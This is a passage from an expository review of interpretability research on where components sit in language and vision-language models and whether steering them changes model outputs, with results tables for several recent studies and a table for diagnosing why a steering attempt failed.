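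Part of the reason is that the edits nearly always worked. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

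They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. On this view, causal tracing finds where a model carries a fact, which may not be the best place to change it. The experiments tested edits to MLP weights on short factual prompts in two models with at most 6 billion parameters. They did not test attention heads or steering.

If edits succeed in almost every layer, a successful edit in the located layer is weak evidence that the location is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about steering. A vector that reliably makes a model refuse requests is a "control handle" on refusal, but calling it the model's own representation of refusal requires further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of prompts.

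### Sign errors in five models

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tested the assumption that steering works once a component has been located, using the same procedure in five models. The models worked on determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. The researchers collected solutions that were correct except for a wrong plus or minus sign. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a single "−" where it needed "+". The researchers replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and studied the model's activations at that point.

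To locate the error, they applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after every layer (the logit lens). They recorded the layer where the written sign's logit exceeded the other sign's by the most, and called the error "late" if that layer was in the last quarter of the network. To steer, they took the direction that favours "−" over "+" and changed the outputs of two late MLP layers along it. At strength 1, the edit removes the part of the output along that direction. At strength 3, it reverses that part and doubles its size.

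The table gives the results at strength 3 for held-out errors where the model wrongly wrote a minus sign. The second column covers all determinant errors where one sign had a clear lead.

| Model | Late determinant errors | Average change in the lead of "−", determinants (logits) | Signs changed, determinants | Signs changed, integrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | −5.37 | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
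| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | −8.14 | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | −4.52 | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | −1.00 | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | −8.96 | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

Across both tasks, 70% to 100% of errors were late, but steering changed from 4% to 93% of the signs. Phi-4 had the highest share of late errors on determinants, and all of its integral errors were late, yet it was the hardest to steer. Llama's 93% is based on only 14 errors.

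The effects were specific to the chosen direction, since a random direction of the same size changed only one sign in 923. But the chosen direction represented the sign itself, not whether the sign was wrong. On determinants, the same edit made 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs wrong, and none of its 72 correct plus signs. Steering therefore controlled which sign Llama wrote, but it would be a poor way to make the model more accurate.

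The researchers fixed their predictions and pass criteria before scoring the held-out problems, and 23 of 29 predictions held. One prediction was that steering would change at most 10% of the signs Phi-4 gave for determinants. They wrote the criteria after studying a first batch of problems, so this prediction was not based only on where the errors occurred.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

Steering shifted the logit difference between the two signs by 8.96 on determinants in Phi-4, more than in any other model. In Mistral the average shift was only 1.00, but a third of the signs changed.

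The edit had to overcome a larger lead in some models than in others. Phi-4's median lead in the first batch of determinants was 17.8 logits, more than twice that of any other model. The edit reduced Phi-4's leads to about 58% of their original size, which would lower a lead of 17.8 to about 10. Across the first batches of both tasks, it changed only two signs, the two with the smallest leads.

More force helped, but less than expected. In a follow-up on a small sample, the researchers chose a separate strength for each error:

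$$\alpha_i = \frac{m_i}{|s_i|}$$

Here $m_i$ is the original lead and $s_i$ is the measured change in the lead per unit of strength. For example, if a lead of 18 falls by 3 logits per unit, a strength of 6 should bring it to zero. Even with these tailored strengths, steering both layers changed only 5 of 10 signs on determinants and 2 of 6 on integrals. At high strengths, the lead fell by only half to two thirds as much as it would have if the response were linear.

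The study's other explanation is redundancy. Fifteen of Phi-4's MLP layers pushed the output towards the chosen sign on determinants, and the two steered layers supplied only 19% of that push. Replacing the outputs of all fifteen with their averages lowered the chosen sign's lead by just 1.34 logits. Self-repair may partly explain the small drop.

This also casts doubt on how well the study had located the errors in Phi-4. A quarter of the network is a large region, and in most of the models the correct signs peaked there as well. Removing the sign direction from five layers the study had identified lowered Phi-4's lead on held-out determinants by 0.19 logits, compared with an average of 2.70 for random sets of five layers. Phi-4 is therefore a better example of the limits of the logit lens than of a well-identified component that resists steering. Ablation would not have reliably predicted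 whether steering works either, because the same test lowered Mistral's lead by only 0.32 logits and Mistral was fairly easy to steer.

The researchers also suggest that the type of layer matters. Some layers pushed towards "−" whatever the model was writing. Others reinforced whichever sign was already ahead, and the researchers expect these to resist steering. The size of the lead explains the results better than the type of layer does. Llama's last important layer clearly reinforced the leading sign, yet steering changed 35% of Llama's signs on determinants and 93% on integrals.

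These results concern MLP layers and one direction in the residual stream. The study also ablated attention heads, but on held-out errors no single head changed the lead by more than about half a logit, so there was no strong head to steer. A large lead would also make steering a head harder, since the head's output is added to the same residual stream.

A trial with weak steering may be a better guide to whether steering will work than a component's location. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compared several ways of forecasting whether steering would change a model's response to one fact without disturbing its responses to others. The response to weak steering was the best predictor of the response to stronger steering, and measures of where the model stored the fact added little. The trial has to be run in each model because the useful layers differ between models. Raj found this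 for residual-stream steering, where the useful layers formed a narrow region in every model.

### Heads chosen by a probe

Steering can also make the model worse. Dutta and colleagues gave three models maths problems and asked for the answer without any working. They built a difference-of-means direction for every head from the problems the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. They compared two ways of choosing eight heads to steer along these directions.

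One method steers the heads whose outputs best allow a linear probe to predict a correct answer. This lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 40.8% to 23.6%. Accuracy fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and rose only for Llama on the easier GSM8K problems, from 66.8% to 73.8%.

The method that Dutta and colleagues propose, COMPASS, chooses heads by their predicted effect on the logits. Let $\delta$ be the vector that steering a head adds to the residual stream per unit of strength. Let $\Delta p$ hold, for each token, how much more often it begins a correct answer than an incorrect one. With $W_U$ as the unembedding matrix, the head's score is

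$$s = (W_U^\top \Delta p) \cdot \delta$$

This resembles direct logit attribution, but it scores the steering vector instead of the head's ordinary output. Steering the eight highest-scoring heads in a band of late layers raised accuracy on GSM8K in all three models. Dutta and colleagues report an average gain of 16 points, but the gains they list for the individual models (16.9, 13.6 and 38.6) average 23.

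On MATH-500, the same method raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in random directions gave 39.7%, so both the heads and the directions mattered. On GSM8K, steering a single head kept 10.0 points of the 18.7-point gain measured in that experiment. Reversing the directions lowered accuracy to 46.8%, compared with 65.0% without steering.

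A probe can succeed on a head that is useless for steering, because the model may not use the information that the probe reads. For example, a head might respond to how difficult a problem looks. Its output would then predict whether the model answers correctly, but shifting that output towards "easy" would not help the model find the answer, and might make the model skip necessary steps.

The comparison with COMPASS is somewhat uneven. The probe's heads could come from any layer, while COMPASS's heads could come only from late layers that had done well on separate development problems. Dutta and colleagues also tried no steering strength below 8 standard deviations for the probe's heads, and a lower strength might have done less harm.

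It is also unclear how much the COMPASS heads contribute to reasoning. Llama's correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and its incorrect ones with a dollar sign. The chosen heads push the model towards the openings of correct answers, and it then writes a short derivation. The heads may therefore only prompt the model to start reasoning, and play no part in the reasoning itself. Starting every answer with "To", without steering, would show how much of the gain comes from the first word. The scores also depend on how the edit would change the logits, so the model may not rely on a high-scoring head without steering.

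Even at a fixed location, a direction that is good for detecting a property may be poor for steering it. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from calling external tools they didn't need. The models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and the researchers steered the residual stream just before the heading's name. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe distinguished the two kinds of step almost perfectly. However, the model still made an average of 1.235 tool calls per held-out maths problem when steered along the probe's weights, compared with 0.235 when steered along the difference of means. The unsteered model made 3.53 calls per problem in the main maths test, so steering along the probe's weights probably had some effect, but much less than steering along the difference of means. This fits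 the earlier distinction between the direction that best detects a property and the direction in which activations move when the property changes.

### A case where steering located heads worked

Stöhr and colleagues had more success with heads chosen by causal tests. They showed three vision-language models an image of two objects and asked, for example, whether one was to the left or right of the other. In a matched image, the objects were swapped, so the same question had the opposite answer. The images included simple drawings, computer-generated scenes and photographs.

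They patched each head's output from the run on one image into the run on the other, using only pairs where the model had answered both questions correctly. Each image served as the clean one in one test and the corrupted one in another, because otherwise a head that always favours "left" could look as though it used the image. Patching the best head alone recovered the whole gap between the two runs in Gemma, 32% of it in Ministral and 26% in InternVL.

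These scores rank heads one at a time, so Stöhr and colleagues also tested them in groups. They replaced the top heads with their average outputs, adding more heads until less than 10% of the original logit difference remained. This took a median of one to twelve heads, depending on the model. These few heads were therefore necessary for the task but far from sufficient. When the researchers instead kept the top heads and ablated the others, at least 71% of the heads had to stay intact to preserve half of the logit difference.

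Stöhr and colleagues steered only these necessary heads, using projective steering, which amplifies each head's deviation from its average. The table gives accuracy on eight combinations of image type and spatial relation.

| Model | Heads in the language model | Heads steered | Accuracy before steering | Average gain (points) | Range of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 69.4% | 7.9 | −0.1 to 18.8 |
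| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 85.0% | 6.5 | −2.3 to 21.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 96.5% | 1.4 | −0.4 to 13.4 |

InternVL had little room to improve, and nearly all of its gain came from photographs. Ministral already answered every question correctly on some tasks. Gemma was at chance on questions about which object was in front, and steering barely changed its answers there. This is to be expected, because amplifying a head's signal can't help if the head carries no signal about the answer.

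Steering an equal number of randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the gains, so the choice of heads mattered. The experimenters did not run the same comparison with heads chosen by a probe, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over earlier methods came from choosing heads by patching and how much came from the steering rule. The rule clearly mattered, since ordinary additive steering, which applies the same shift to every image, lowered Ministral's average accuracy by 0.3 points.

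Projective steering had small side effects. On three sets of general questions about images, it changed the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by between −1.9 and +0.1 points.

### What a failed attempt implies about a head

A steering failure is hard to interpret because the result can depend on the steering rule, as it did here. If Stöhr and colleagues had tried only additive steering, they could have concluded that the heads were no use for changing the model's answers.

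In some models, a head may matter even though no fixed direction improves its output. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, ablating one head had two to five times as large an effect as ablating the others, but a steering direction built from some of the data gave almost no improvement on the rest. The paper's explanation is that TabPFN infers the relationship between the columns afresh from each table, so no single direction represents the task. This is plausible, but the steering result comes from one synthetic task, and a poorly chosen direction could produce the same failure.

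Any steering attempt tests a head together with a direction, a strength, a token position and a rule for applying the edit. When an attempt fails, a few more measurements on the same prompts can narrow down the reason.

| Steering the head | Further measurement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the logit difference but not the answer | The original lead is large | The edit works but is too weak to overturn the answer |
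| Moves neither | Patching the head's whole output moves the logit difference | The direction or the size of the edit is wrong |
| Moves neither | Patching has an effect only when another head changes too | The other head compensates for this one, or the two work together |
| Moves neither | Patching has no effect, alone or with likely partners | The head passes on little that matters for these prompts |
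| Makes answers worse | Random directions of the same size do similar damage | The edit disrupts the model in general |

Failed steering counts most against a claim about a specific direction. Suppose a researcher claims that a head passes the name "Mary" along a particular direction, and finds that patching the head's whole output changes the logit difference but moving the output along that direction by its full natural difference does not. That direction then carries little of what the head passes on. The head could still be one of the most important in the model, with its signal in the other 63 dimensions of its output.
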